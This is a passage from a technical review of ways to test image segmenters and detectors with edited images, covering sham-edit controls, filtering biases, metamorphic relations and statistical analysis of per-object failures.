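The researchers compared Gen4Seg with seven other editing methods on Pascal VOC images. They used two measures based on neural-network features to score how much an edit disturbs an object's structure. Lower scores are better. The table shows six of the eight methods.

| Editor | DINO distance, material | Masked LPIPS, material | DINO distance, colour | Masked LPIPS, colour |
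|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended Latent Diffusion | 0.081 | 0.413 | 0.092 | 0.384 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.059 | 0.393 | 0.043 | 0.359 |
| Plug-and-Play | 0.047 | 0.329 | 0.021 | 0.295 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.038 | 0.255 | 0.014 | 0.272 |
| The 2024 version of Gen4Seg | 0.007 | 0.189 | 0.005 | 0.196 |
| Gen4Seg | 0.004 | 0.154 | 0.002 | 0.108 |

Gen4Seg clearly preserves structure best, but according to the paper, both measures assess the area that the editor was supposed to change, and leakage happens outside it. Blended Latent Diffusion, which has the worst scores, leaves the background alone and redraws the object. Plug-and-Play scores better but disturbs the details next to the object. Redrawing the object is the greater danger in a test that reuses the original labels, because the object's outline may move, while disturbing the background is worse in a test of how neighbouring objects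 respond.

Without any of the method's components, the DINO distance was 0.052. The energy term alone lowered it to 0.036, the restoring step alone lowered it to 0.010, and combining both with ControlNet lowered it to 0.005. It is odd that the restoring step, which only restores the background, has the largest effect on a measure of the object. The DINO distance may cover more of the image than the paper suggests.

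An editor that does nothing would score a perfect zero on both measures, so another check is needed to show whether the edit happened. In the test of the method's separate parts, the researchers used CLIP to check whether each edited image matched its new description better than the old one. With the full method, 74% did, up from 59% with none of the parts. About a quarter of the full method's edits therefore failed, before any filtering.

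The absolute values also depend on the set-up. In a separate test of caption length, short captions like the benchmark's gave a DINO distance of 0.109, compared with 0.004 in the main comparison. Captions of about 60 tokens raised it to 0.242. Comparing the pixels outside the mask before and after each edit would measure leakage more directly than any of these figures.

### Sham edits for each kind of change

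Gen4Seg ran its editor with the original descriptions as a sham edit, so the editor added and removed noise as usual but had no new colour or material to apply. Average mIoU over the 13 models fell by 1.24 points on Pascal VOC (from 84.43 to 83.19) and by 0.69 points on COCO-Stuff (from 44.58 to 43.89).

Rebuilding an image has a small effect compared with some attribute edits but not others, although the researchers call it negligible by comparison. On Pascal VOC, it accounts for 5% of the total drop from the original photographs to the material edits, but 31% of the much smaller drop to the colour edits. Mask2Former lost 0.55 points from rebuilding, while X-Decoder lost 2.63, more than the further 1.31 points it lost from the colour change. Using the rebuilt images as the reference, as the benchmark does for appearance edits, removes this part of the drop.

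Comparing a real edit with a sham edit probably doesn't remove all the effects of editing artefacts. In the sham, both runs use the same description, so the areas inside and outside the mask fit together. In a real edit the descriptions differ, which can leave a seam between those areas that the sham doesn't have. For a red bus, a stricter sham would ask for a barely different shade of red, so that the editor runs its full process with almost no visible change.

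The performance drop caused by a sham edit also varies greatly between editors, so a figure measured with one editor can't be applied to another. With the style-transfer program that Theodoridis and colleagues used, sham edits reduced the segmenters' AP by 42%.

Gen4Seg has no sham control for its geometry edits. The program moves or shrinks the object's pixels, then a diffusion model repaints the part of the old area that the object no longer covers, with a softened border. Gen4Seg compares the edited images with unedited photographs using GradNorm, a score for detecting images unlike the training data. The score distributions overlap by 92% for resized objects and 93% for moved ones, compared with 84% and 83% for the editor from *ImageNet-E*. This suggests that the edited images are fairly ordinary inputs for a network, but it doesn't measure how much the repainting lowers mIoU.

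A sham for an object-level edit has to repeat the cutting, pasting and filling without changing the scene:

- For moving, cut the object out, fill the gap, and paste the object back where it was.
- For resizing, do the same, but first shrink the object and enlarge it again so that it loses as much detail as in the real edit.
- For insertion, paste a patch of matching background in the outline of the object, with the same blending. With a generative editor, ask for nothing but background in that area.
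- For removal, run the inpainter on an empty area of the same size and shape, as Shetty, Schiele and Fritz did with their flipped masks. Alternatively, let it erase the object and then paste the object back over the fill, which leaves only the traces around the border.

None of these controls is perfect. A patch of road pasted onto a road has a much fainter edge than a dog pasted onto a road, so the sham edit understates the effect of a pasted edge. The plain ovals in the street-scene experiments overstate it, because they add a new thing to detect as well as an edge. Running both kinds of control gives a lower and an upper estimate of the effect.

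Suppose that inserting a dog changes some other detection in 12 of 100 scenes, and inserting a patch of road does so in 9. The dog's net effect is then 3 scenes in 100. If the tester reported only the 12, three quarters of the apparent weakness would be due to pasting.

### A filter that can remove real failures

Gen4Seg discards bad images in two automatic stages. The first uses CLIP to drop whole images that don't match the new description or differ too much from the original. The second works on individual pixels and uses another segmenter, UperNet, as a stand-in for the models under test.

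The program computes UperNet's average loss for each class on real photographs. The loss at a pixel is the negative logarithm of the probability that UperNet gives to the correct label, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a mistake. If the loss at a pixel in an edited image is more than twice the class average, or less than half of it, the program deletes that pixel's label so that it no longer counts in the score.

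The reasoning behind the rule is that an unusual loss indicates a failed edit, such as a bus whose rear half has turned into road. But a segmenter that fails on a well-edited wooden bus also produces a large loss. For a class with an average loss of 0.2, the rule removes every pixel that UperNet mislabels. It keeps only pixels with a loss between 0.1 and 0.4, where UperNet gave the correct label a probability between 67% and 90%. Where UperNet chooses the wrong label, the correct one has a probability of at most 50%, so the loss is at least 0.69.

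The lower limit is just as strict. It would delete any pixel that UperNet labels correctly with more than 90% confidence, and most photographs contain many such pixels. But in a test on 200 edited Pascal VOC images, the filter covered more than a tenth of the picture in only 14, so the program probably applies the limit more loosely than the formula states.

Deleting UperNet's mistakes favours models that make the same ones. If UperNet and PSPNet both label the wooden bus a sofa, the error no longer counts against PSPNet, but a transformer model that fails in different places is still marked down for its errors. Since UperNet had a convolutional backbone here, the filter should favour the convolutional models. They still did worst on the appearance edits, so the bias can't explain that result, though it may have narrowed the gap. The near-tie between architectures on the geometry edits is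 more open to doubt.

The researchers tried three other surrogates and concluded that the choice hardly matters. Mask2Former rejected 23 of the 200 images and UperNet rejected 14. CLIP accuracy on the remaining images was slightly higher with Mask2Former, at 0.903 compared with 0.879. The images kept by each surrogate therefore match their descriptions about equally well, but these results don't show whether the 13 models would keep their scores or ranking under a different surrogate, which is what matters for a benchmark.

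One remedy would be to run the filter on the sham edits as well. The filter could then exclude pixels where UperNet fails even though the editor made no intended change, since the editor is the likely cause. It should keep pixels where UperNet fails only after the bus turns to wood, because these may show a real weakness. Reporting the scores with and without the filter would show how much it affects the results.

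People also selected the final images by hand. They left out animals and people facing the camera because the diffusion model tends to spoil faces. This is sensible, but it means the scores for "person" or "dog" come from an unusual selection of people and dogs.

### Edits made from written instructions

Many newer editors need only an instruction. In *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) asked whether such editors are good enough for software testing. Of the ten edits they studied, six are types that testers could already make with older programs. The other four replace part of the picture with something new, which the researchers call semantic replacement.

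They tried four methods. In three, a multimodal language model (LLaVA, CogVLM or GPT-4V) receives the photograph and describes how it would look after the edit, and a diffusion model then generates the edited image. The fourth, InstructPix2Pix, is a diffusion model trained to follow instructions directly.

Twenty PhD students judged the images, with two students and 50 seed images for each edit. They scored each image from 0 to 5 on alignment (whether the requested change happened), faithfulness (whether everything else stayed the same) and validity (whether the whole image makes sense). The researchers hid ten pairs of identical images among the questions, which should score 0 for alignment and 5 for both faithfulness and validity. Every judge passed this check. The table shows the average alignment scores.

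| Edit | Four instruction-based methods | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the contrast | 0.6 to 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Rotate by 180 degrees | 0.0 to 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Van Gogh style | 2.5 to 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Snow, general photographs | 0.6 to 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Snow, driving scenes | 0.1 to 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Close a person's eyes | 0.1 to 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Library as background | 1.1 to 2.6 | – |
| Clothes on a dog | 0.7 to 2.3 | – |
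| Bionic legs on a dog | 1.1 to 2.1 | – |
| Glasses on a dog | 2.4 to 4.2 | – |

The instruction-based methods failed completely at rotation and almost completely at contrast, though a few lines of ordinary code can do both perfectly. The researchers conclude that the methods work well for semantic replacement, but all four met the researchers' own standard, a score above 2, only for the glasses. For the background, the clothes and the legs, only one of the four did.

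An editing method can score high on faithfulness by leaving the image unchanged. On snowy driving scenes, InstructPix2Pix scored 5.0 for faithfulness and 4.9 for validity but only 0.1 for alignment, because it mostly returned the original photograph. The older method added the snow and scored 4.2 for alignment, but it altered so much else that it scored 0.2 for faithfulness. A tester who checked only one of the three scores could have accepted either flawed set of images, depending on which score they chose.

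The researchers then counted how often the edits caused errors in three image classifiers. They didn't test detectors or segmenters. The four semantic replacements caused errors in 0.8% to 13.2% of the images, depending on the edit, editor and classifier. Higher contrast caused errors in 6.0% to 8.4%.

The classifiers' error rates were highest, at 14.4% to 16.0%, on general photographs edited with the older snow method. The judges found that this method added practically no snow to these photographs (0.1 for alignment) but rated the images 4.5 for both faithfulness and validity. The errors therefore can't be due to snow, and the most likely cause is some trace of the processing. Where the language models added some snow, the error rates were only 3.6% to 5.2%.

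In the journal version of *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that semantic replacement triggers faults unique to these edits. The 2024 figures don't establish this, because they give only an error rate for each edit. The photographs a classifier gets wrong when a dog is dressed in clothes may be the same ones it gets wrong when the contrast is raised. Identifying faults that only the new edits expose would require listing the seed images that pass under every older edit but fail under a new one, then checking that the new images are valid. The validity check matters because the highest error rates among the semantic replacements came from InstructPix2Pix's library backgrounds, which also had the lowest validity score for that edit.

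Automatic scores were little help in judging the quality of edits. Of the four methods, InstructPix2Pix had the best Inception Score but the worst Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), though both are standard measures of realism. For the glasses, LLaVA, CogVLM and GPT-4V all had a CLIP alignment score of 0.50, while their human scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.8. Because Gen4Seg's first filter relies on CLIP, it probably let some failed edits through, so the selection by hand was necessary.

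### Checking where an image changed

A more direct check compares the two images pixel by pixel. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, use one in a test of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ask a model to explain an answer, edit the feature that it cites, and see whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited picture. Before they count a result, they verify the edit in four steps:

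1. A detector and the segmenter SAM 2 outline the target object, and the program widens the outline a little. For an added object, they use the edited image, and for any other edit the original.
2. The program aligns the two images to cancel small shifts of the whole picture.
3. It marks a pixel as changed if the colour, the edges or the local structure differ by more than a set amount.
4. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did.

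If an edit fails, the editor gets one more attempt, which rescues about a fifth of the failures. The researchers exclude the rest.

This method doesn't use the model under test, so it can't delete a pixel because a segmenter got it wrong. It also catches edits that change nothing, to which the structure measures give high scores. But its limits are too loose for testing detectors and segmenters. In a 640 by 480 pixel image where the object fills a tenth of the area, the rule allows changes to nearly 83,000 pixels outside the object, or 2.7 times the object's area. Testing whether recolouring a bus affects how a model handles the pedestrian beside it requires a limit close to zero, at least around the pedestrian.

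Because of the alignment step, the check won't flag an edit in which the editor has shifted the whole picture by three pixels, but every box in the detector's output will have moved. The program also needs to detect an added object before it can outline it, so insertions that detectors tend to miss may fail the check and be dropped, even though an insertion test is meant to find them. A tester who pastes in the object already knows its mask and can skip this detection step.

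Two people also judged 128 of the edits. The automatic check agreed with one of them in 89.8% of cases and with the other in 95.3%, while the two people agreed with each other in 86.7%. The check's agreement rates are high partly because the two people accepted most of the edits, at least 100 and 112 respectively. A check that approved every edit would have agreed with them at least 78% and 87.5% of the time.

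### When changing one attribute changes another

Even an edit that stays inside its mask can change more than the tester intended. Gen4Seg notes that changing an object's material to wood may also turn it brown. The diffusion model learned from pictures in which wood is usually brown, so it can change material and colour together. A mask cannot separate the two changes because they affect the same pixels.

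Colour edits did far less harm than material edits on Pascal-EA, so colour alone can't explain much of the damage from material edits. But subtracting the colour damage from the material damage would be a mistake, because colour can matter more when the usual texture is gone, as it did for the segmenters that Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues trained. A model might recognize a brown bus with a normal surface and a red wooden bus, but miss a brown wooden bus.

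Separating the effect of colour from that of material takes four versions of the same bus: the original red one, a brown one, a red wooden one and a brown wooden one. A program can make the red wooden bus from the brown wooden one by restoring the original hue at each pixel and keeping the brightness, which preserves the grain, so the generator doesn't have to run again. If the model performs better on the red wooden bus than on the brown wooden one, the brown colour was part of the problem.

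Other edits also change several attributes at once. Adding snow covers the ground but also makes the picture brighter and greyer, and a metal finish adds reflections. In some cases these attributes also occur together in real scenes, so a test of how well a model performs in real snow should keep the grey light. Researchers need to separate the attributes only if they want to claim which one the model depends on.

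### Human judges and unedited photographs

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and Mas'Udi), which combines diffusion and language models to create test images, reports that 2,500 participants found the images valid and realistic, with high agreement. Large human studies like this often serve as the final proof that edited images are sound. They are good evidence that the labels still apply, because people can tell whether a bus is still a bus, but they are no evidence that the processing is harmless to a neural network, since human judges also found the failed snow edits valid.

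Human checks and sham edits therefore cannot replace each other. People can catch a wrong label, a missing leg or an edit that never happened, but a sham edit can reveal the effect of traces that nobody sees. Human judges are most useful when they answer separate questions about the target, the rest of the image and the label, as in the study of instruction-based edits, and when the test includes identical image pairs to check their attention.

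The remaining check is to look for the same failure in unedited photographs. Gen4Seg recommends confirming its results on real data, as both ContextShift and Shetty, Schiele and Fritz did with theirs. Unedited photographs have no seams or repainted areas, but comparing them can't isolate a cause by itself. These comparisons are most persuasive alongside edits, because the two methods have different flaws and a result found with both is unlikely to come from the flaws of either.

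Real counterparts are scarce for some edits, such as a full-size bus made of wood. Weather is easier, because the ACDC dataset pairs street photographs taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness with photographs of the same places in normal conditions. A tester could measure how much accuracy each segmenter loses in real fog and in generated fog. If the models that lose the most in one also lose the most in the other, the generated fog is a usable substitute for ranking them, even if the size of the drop differs.

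## Designing a test with both kinds of edit

To compare object-level and appearance-level edits fairly, the tester should apply all of them, along with their sham edits, to the same photographs and score each object separately. The tester should also settle the details before seeing any outputs, because many of these choices can change the result.

### The question and the seed images

To be testable, a question about a detector's robustness must specify the object to be found, the feature that changes and the outcome that counts as a failure. For example, does inserting a car near a pedestrian make the detector stop detecting the pedestrian more often than recolouring a car that was already there? The tester should also record the confidence threshold, the rule for matching boxes and the strength of each edit.

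The choice of seed images determines which photographs the answer applies to. *DeepSample* (2024), which deals with choosing test inputs for neural networks, starts from the *N* images that a model may meet in use. If *zᵢ* is 1 when the model fails on image *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the failure rate is

θ = (1/*N*) Σ *zᵢ*.

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of θ but may contain few failures. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) instead samples more heavily from images the model is likely to get wrong and corrects for this uneven selection when estimating accuracy.

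Without the correction, a test that oversamples crowded scenes can overstate the failure rate. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 street photographs are crowded. A tester edits 100 crowded and 100 uncrowded photographs, and the detector fails on 20 of the crowded ones and 2 of the uncrowded ones. The raw failure rate is 22 in 200, or 11%. But only a tenth of the photographs are crowded, so the estimate for the whole collection is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%.

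Every seed image should also allow every planned edit. Otherwise the edits will be tested on different objects, as they were in ContextShift. For the question about pedestrians, each photograph needs a parked car to recolour and an empty space of similar size for the inserted car. The results then apply only to such photographs, but the comparison between edits is fair.

### What the output should be after each edit

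The expected output depends on what the model has to report. Traffic-light detectors report both where a light is and whether it tells drivers to stop or go. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TigAug*, tested four such detectors with 12 kinds of edit and two metamorphic relations. If *m* is the detector, *i* the seed image and τ the edit, the relations are

- for weather and camera effects: *m*(τ(*i*)) = *m*(*i*);
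- for changes to the lights themselves: *m*(τ(*i*)) = τ(*m*(*i*)).

Under the first relation, adding snow should leave the output unchanged. Under the second, the output should change in the same way as the image. If a traffic light moves 20 pixels to the right, its box should too, and if a red light turns green, its label should change from "stop" to "go".

To recolour a traffic light, the program cuts out the light, fills the gap and changes the hue so that red becomes green or green becomes red. This leaves the lit bulb in the wrong place, because red belongs at the top of a vertical light, so the program turns the light upside down before blending it back in and changing its label. It handles arrows separately so that "stop left" becomes "go left". It also changes every red and green light in the picture, so that lights that matched before the edit still match afterwards.

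Rotating a traffic light can also change its meaning. When the program turns a vertical light on its side, a left-pointing arrow may then mean "go straight", so the label has to change too.

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, define a feature as relevant to a task if two images that differ only in that feature can have different correct labels. If changing a feature never changes the correct label, the feature is irrelevant, and the model's output should stay the same. Colour is therefore relevant for a model that reports the state of a traffic light, but irrelevant for one that only locates the light.

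The table applies this reasoning to the common edits.

| Edit | Expected output | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Insert an object | One new detection; the others stay | It covers part of another object, or the model has no label for it |
| Remove an object | Its detection disappears; the others stay | Something behind it comes into view |
| Move an object | Its box moves with it; the label stays | It covers or uncovers something else |
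| Resize an object | Its box scales with it; the label stays | It becomes too small to recognize |
| Rotate an object | Its box fits the new outline; the label stays | Its direction has a meaning, as with an arrow |
| Replace the background | Boxes and labels of the kept objects stay | The new background contains objects of its own |
| Recolour an object | No change | Colour determines the class or state |
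| Change material or texture | No change | The result is a model or sculpture of the object |
| Sham edit | No change | None |

Insertions that cover other objects need the most care. If an inserted car completely hides a pedestrian, the model is correct not to detect the pedestrian. If the car hides only the legs, the correct box depends on whether the dataset labels the visible part of a person or the whole body. A tester who pastes in the car knows its exact outline and can calculate how much of each object remains visible. The simplest solution is to count only objects that the car doesn't cover at all and to report partly covered ones separately.

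A program also has to update the labels correctly. For a quarter turn, TigAug swaps the width and height of the box, but for other angles a program needs the object's outline. For example, if an oval object 100 pixels long and 40 wide is turned by 45 degrees, it fits in a square with sides of 76 pixels. Rotating its original box and drawing a new box around the result gives a square with sides of 99 pixels. A perfect detection would have an IoU of 0.59 with that label.

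### Making the edits comparable

If an inserted car is large and close to the pedestrian while the recoloured car is small and far away, the insertion may do more harm for those reasons alone. The tester can avoid this by using the same car for both edits. Suppose a parked car stands 200 pixels to the left of a pedestrian. One edited image recolours that car, and another adds a copy of it 200 pixels to the right of the pedestrian. The edited objects then have the same area, type and distance from the pedestrian. Across all the photographs, the copy should appear on the left as often as on the right.

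Distance is best measured in multiples of the pedestrian's height, because a gap of 100 pixels is wide for a distant pedestrian and narrow for a close one.

Strength is harder to match, because a change of hue and an added car have no common unit. The average change per pixel doesn't provide one, because it ignores what the pixels show. Inserting a black car on dark asphalt changes the pixel values only slightly, and much less than painting a black car white, even though only the insertion adds an object to the scene.

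The tester can avoid needing a common unit by running each edit at several strengths. If every change of hue causes fewer losses than inserting a car at any distance, insertion does more harm over the tested range, however the two scales relate. If the ranges of results overlap, the ranking depends on the strengths.

Which model does better can also depend on the strength of the edit. Suppose that detector A stops detecting 1% of cars after a small change of hue and 15% after a large one, while detector B stops detecting 3% and 7%. A would do better in a test with only the small change, and B would do better in a test with only the large one.

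TigAug used one setting for most of its edits. Averaged over the detectors and two datasets, mAP fell by 17.1% when TigAug shrank the picture and by 63.9% when it rotated the lights. To shrink a picture, TigAug added a border 320 pixels wide in total and then reduced the result to the original size, which scales everything in an image 1,280 pixels wide to 80%. Scaling to 40% would surely have lowered mAP more, so these figures don't show that detectors generally tolerate changes in size better than rotation.

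*Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) looks for the smallest change to each image that reveals a fault. This threshold is informative for edits such as blur, where models usually do worse as the edit gets stronger. It can mislead for rotation, because the detectors in ContextShift did worse at 90 degrees than at 180. Testing a fixed set of strengths and reporting the result at each one avoids this problem.

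### Checking the edits and running the models

Before running the models, the tester should use the checks described earlier to reject failed edits, applying the same rules to real and sham edits. If any edited version of a seed image is rejected, the tester should discard the whole set for that image. Otherwise, the different kinds of edit will again come from different photographs.

Poor edits can make a detector look weaker than it is, as the TigAug results show. Human judges found an average of 27.9% of the edited images unnatural. For seven of the 12 edits, including four of the five changes to the lights, the share was between 32% and 56%. When Lu and colleagues removed the unnatural images, the original detectors' mAP fell by less, so some of the apparent weakness came from poor edits. They conclude that the images need no manual cleaning, but they base this on retraining, where removing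 the unnatural images made little difference.

All images should use the same file format and preprocessing. The tester should save every candidate box that scores above a very low threshold, such as 0.01, not just the final detections. For a segmenter, the probability of each class at each pixel is worth saving. These records show whether a lost object just missed being reported or disappeared entirely.

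### Matching the outputs and scoring each object

To match a detector's output to the objects in an edited image, the tester first changes the seed image's labels to reflect the edit. The program then pairs each labelled box with at most one detection, starting with the pair that overlaps most and ignoring the class. It accepts a pair only if the IoU is at least 0.5. Comparing the pairs before and after the edit gives four kinds of failure:

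- *Lost.* The detector found the object before the edit, but no detection matches it afterwards.
- *Relabelled.* A detection still matches the object, but its label has changed from right to wrong.
- *Shifted.* The label is still right, but the box fits clearly worse, for example because its IoU with the labelled box has fallen by more than 0.1.
- *Added.* A new detection matches neither a labelled object nor any detection in the seed image.

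The program ignores the class at first because otherwise a pedestrian relabelled as a bicycle would count as one lost object and one added object. The strict equality rule that Wang used for MetaOD flags an image for any of these changes without distinguishing them. The distinction matters in practice because a car that brakes automatically can tolerate a slightly shifted box around a pedestrian, but not a missing box.

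The tester should also count recoveries, which are objects the detector missed in the seed image but found after the edit. If an edit causes 40 losses and 40 recoveries, the total number of detected objects stays the same even though 80 results changed.

AP can hide missed objects, as ContextShift showed, and it doesn't show which objects the detector missed. In some TigAug images, the detector found the edited traffic light but missed or mislabelled an unedited one. Errors on edited and unedited lights both lower mAP, so the average drop of 36.5% for the five changes to the lights combines the detectors' response to the edited lights with side effects on the others.

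For segmenters, the tester should calculate one score for the edited object and another for the untouched region, leaving out a narrow band around the edit where pixels may have blended. Every pixel inside the object's outline has the same correct label, so IoU there is the share of pixels that the model labels correctly. If the label "bus" spreads onto the road, that error appears in the score for the untouched region.

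A single mIoU for the whole image can hide a serious failure. If a model has 19 classes and its IoU for "person" falls from 0.80 to 0.40 while the others stay the same, its mIoU falls by 0.40 / 19, or about 2 points. It would fall by the same amount if every class lost about 2 points, which would be a much smaller problem for segmenting pedestrians.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a tester takes 400 street photographs, each with five objects that the detector finds and no edit touches, for a total of 2,000 objects. One edited version of each photograph contains an inserted car. In the sham version, the editor instead pastes a patch of matching road in the same place.

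| | Lost after the sham edit | Kept after the sham edit |
|---|---|---|
| Lost after the insertion | 10 | 50 |
| Kept after the insertion | 14 | 1,926 |

The detector loses 60 objects after the insertion (3.0%) and 24 after the sham edit (1.2%). The net effect of the car is 1.8 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether this difference could be due to chance. It uses only the objects for which the two edits gave different results, since the other 1,936 provide no evidence about which edit does more harm. If the car made no difference, an object lost under only one edit would be equally likely to be lost under either. Here the split is 50 to 14, and the test statistic is

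(50 − 14)² / (50 + 14) = 36² / 64 = 20.25.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 20.25 or more only about 7 times in a million. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect is 1.0 to 2.6 points.

These calculations assume that the 2,000 objects are independent, but they are not, because the five objects in each photograph share the same inserted car, lighting and camera. In a crowded scene, the car may disrupt several detections at once. Losing 50 detections across 50 photographs is therefore much stronger evidence of a general effect than losing 50 across 10 photographs.

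A standard correction for this multiplies the variance by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of objects in each photograph and ρ is the correlation between their results. With five objects and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples. The confidence interval then widens to between 0.4 and 3.2 points, and the test statistic falls to about 6.75. The effect is still unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is much less certain.

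The tester doesn't need to know the correlation. A program can draw 400 photographs at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and include all the objects and edited versions that belong to each photograph drawn. It calculates the net effect, then repeats the draw and calculation several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If a few photographs account for most of the losses, the results will vary widely depending on how often those photographs are drawn.

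Sometimes even the photographs are not independent. One of TigAug's two datasets consists of video sequences, in which neighbouring frames show nearly the same lights. For such data, the program should draw whole sequences instead of single frames.

Comparing the two kinds of edit requires subtracting one net effect from the other. Suppose the detector loses 0.9% of the untouched objects when a parked car is recoloured and 0.7% under the matching sham edit. The net effect of recolouring is 0.2 points, so insertion, with a net effect of 1.8 points, does 1.6 points more harm. The same random draws give a confidence interval for this difference. A test of four models with six edits at five strengths involves 120 such comparisons, and about six would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if no edit had any effect. The tester should therefore name the main comparison in advance or use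 a stricter significance level.

### A fixed list of edits for a hand detector

Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) describe a planned and documented test in *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting*. Their program, SemProbes, tests detectors with a list of conditions that they should meet in use. In the demonstration, a YOLOv10 detector is used to detect hands in the view of a camera above a saw table. A system of this kind puts the saw into a safe state when a hand comes too close to the blade.

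The list of edits comes from a description of where and how the system will operate. It covers the people, their activities, the environment and the sensors, with several levels for each factor. A user uploads a photograph, marks the area to change and chooses a factor, and a diffusion model repaints that area. The program then runs the detector, shows the results before and after the edit, and saves the images, settings and scores. The table shows the published changes in precision and recall.

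| Edit | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-resistant glove | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Motion blur on the hand | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Heavy sawdust | −0.26 | −0.39 |
| Low light | −0.12 | −0.20 |

Recall matters most here, because a missed hand could lead to an injury. If the figures are absolute changes, the glove made the detector miss another 27 of every 100 hands. Reporting precision and recall separately for each condition is much more useful than averaging them over all four, which would hide the difference between sawdust and motion blur.

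The test has no sham edit, in which the diffusion model would repaint a bare hand as a bare hand. The motion blur result is a partial substitute. If the diffusion model also repainted the hand for that edit, and the blur was clearly visible, then repainting alone did almost no harm. The paper gives no sample size, so the precision of its figures is unclear. Heavy sawdust may also hide most of a hand, in which case the loss would reflect reduced visibility more than the detector's reliance on a hand's usual appearance.

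The saved records are the most useful part of the design because they let another person inspect the edited images, repeat the test after the detector changes, and add a missing sham edit later. The records should also include the edits the tester rejected, so that the failure rates are trustworthy.

### Searching for failures

A fixed list of edits can reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to test. A search keeps changing an image until the model fails. Three recent methods search for different things, but like TrashFuzz, they show which failures are possible, not how common they are.

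Chen and colleagues' program, Detect, looks for single features that affect a model. It generates an image with StyleGAN, an image generator whose internal settings, or channels, each control a fairly specific visual feature. The program first estimates which channels affect the model's output most, then changes them one at a time and records any change that lowers the model's score for the object by more than 40%. When relevant and irrelevant features need to be separated, a vision-language model compares the images before and after the edit and classifies the changed feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If an irrelevant feature has a large effect, the program reports it as a sign that the model relies on the wrong evidence.

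For a YOLOv8 car detector, the features with the largest effects included colour saturation, a bronze tint and contrast. Chen and colleagues suggest that the detector may rely on a wide mix of contextual signals, but these three features concern appearance and give little information about which objects surround the car. The researchers also acknowledge that the method was less effective for cars than for their other tasks, probably because only large changes disrupt the detector.

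The 40% limit applies to the model's raw score before it is converted to a probability, so it is less strict than it sounds. If a raw score falls by 40%, from 5 to 3, the usual conversion lowers the probability only from 0.99 to 0.95, and the detector would still report the car with high confidence. Features found this way influence the score but do not necessarily cause lost detections.

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, search for complete failures. Their method, HyNeA, uses a diffusion model to generate a street scene from random noise. It then adjusts a small additional network that steers the diffusion model, to change the detector's output while keeping the image close to the first version. It stops when the detector fails.

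On driving scenes, HyNeA changed 100% of the YOLOv8 detections it counted, using about 6 detector runs per image. GIFTbench, an older search method, changed 72% and needed 232 runs per image. These figures show that HyNeA searches efficiently, but they don't imply that YOLOv8 is wrong about most street scenes.

Two details of the scoring also make the 100% hard to interpret. The researchers counted only the five detections with the highest confidence, and their formula seems to compare detections by rank, the first before the edit with the first after it, and so on. If a car and a person swapped ranks, the formula would count two errors even though both objects kept their labels. Matching detections by their position in the image would prevent this.

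People also checked whether the edited objects were still recognizable, but only for a separate set of images made to test classifiers. They judged that 79% of HyNeA's images in that set still showed the original class. Nobody checked the driving scenes this way, so some of the "missed" cars may no longer have looked like cars.

For segmenters, Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful edits. Their program, SegRMT, can add noise, blank out areas or lines, and remove or disturb a colour channel. It doesn't insert or remove objects. The algorithm gives each edited image the score

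(1 − IoU) × PSNR / 20,

or zero if PSNR is below 20 decibels. PSNR measures how close an edited image is to the original, with higher values meaning less change. The program therefore favours edits that do a lot of harm while changing the pixels little.

The mIoU of a DeepLabV3 segmenter on Cityscapes fell from 79.4% to 6.4%, with an average PSNR of 24. Some combination of these distortions therefore makes the model fail almost completely, but a single average for the whole image doesn't show how much of the drop came from noise, missing areas or lost colour, or whether the model confused roads, cars or people.

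PSNR is also a weak guarantee that the labels still apply, because it averages error over the whole image. By itself, the limit of 20 would allow 1% of the pixels to change from black to white. In a Cityscapes image, that is about 21,000 pixels, enough to fill a 145-by-145 square and hide a distant pedestrian. Mzoughi and colleagues also restrict how many pixels each distortion can change, but a separate limit for each labelled object would be safer.

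Qiu, Wang and Poon (2023), in *An empirical study of fault detection effectiveness of metamorphic testing*, compared how well input-driven and output-driven metamorphic methods find faults in object detectors. Judging by their names, input-driven methods start from ways to change the image, and output-driven methods start from how the output should change. The input-driven methods found faults more effectively, which is a good reason to choose them when the aim is to find and fix errors rather than to estimate how common they are.

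A search and a fixed list work best in sequence, with the search first. If a search finds that a bronze tint lowers a detector's scores for cars, the tester can add the tint to the fixed list, choose several strengths, and apply the tint and, separately, a sham edit to a random sample of real photographs. The sample should exclude images from the search. The search selected the tint for its effect on those images, so including them would inflate the measured failure rate.
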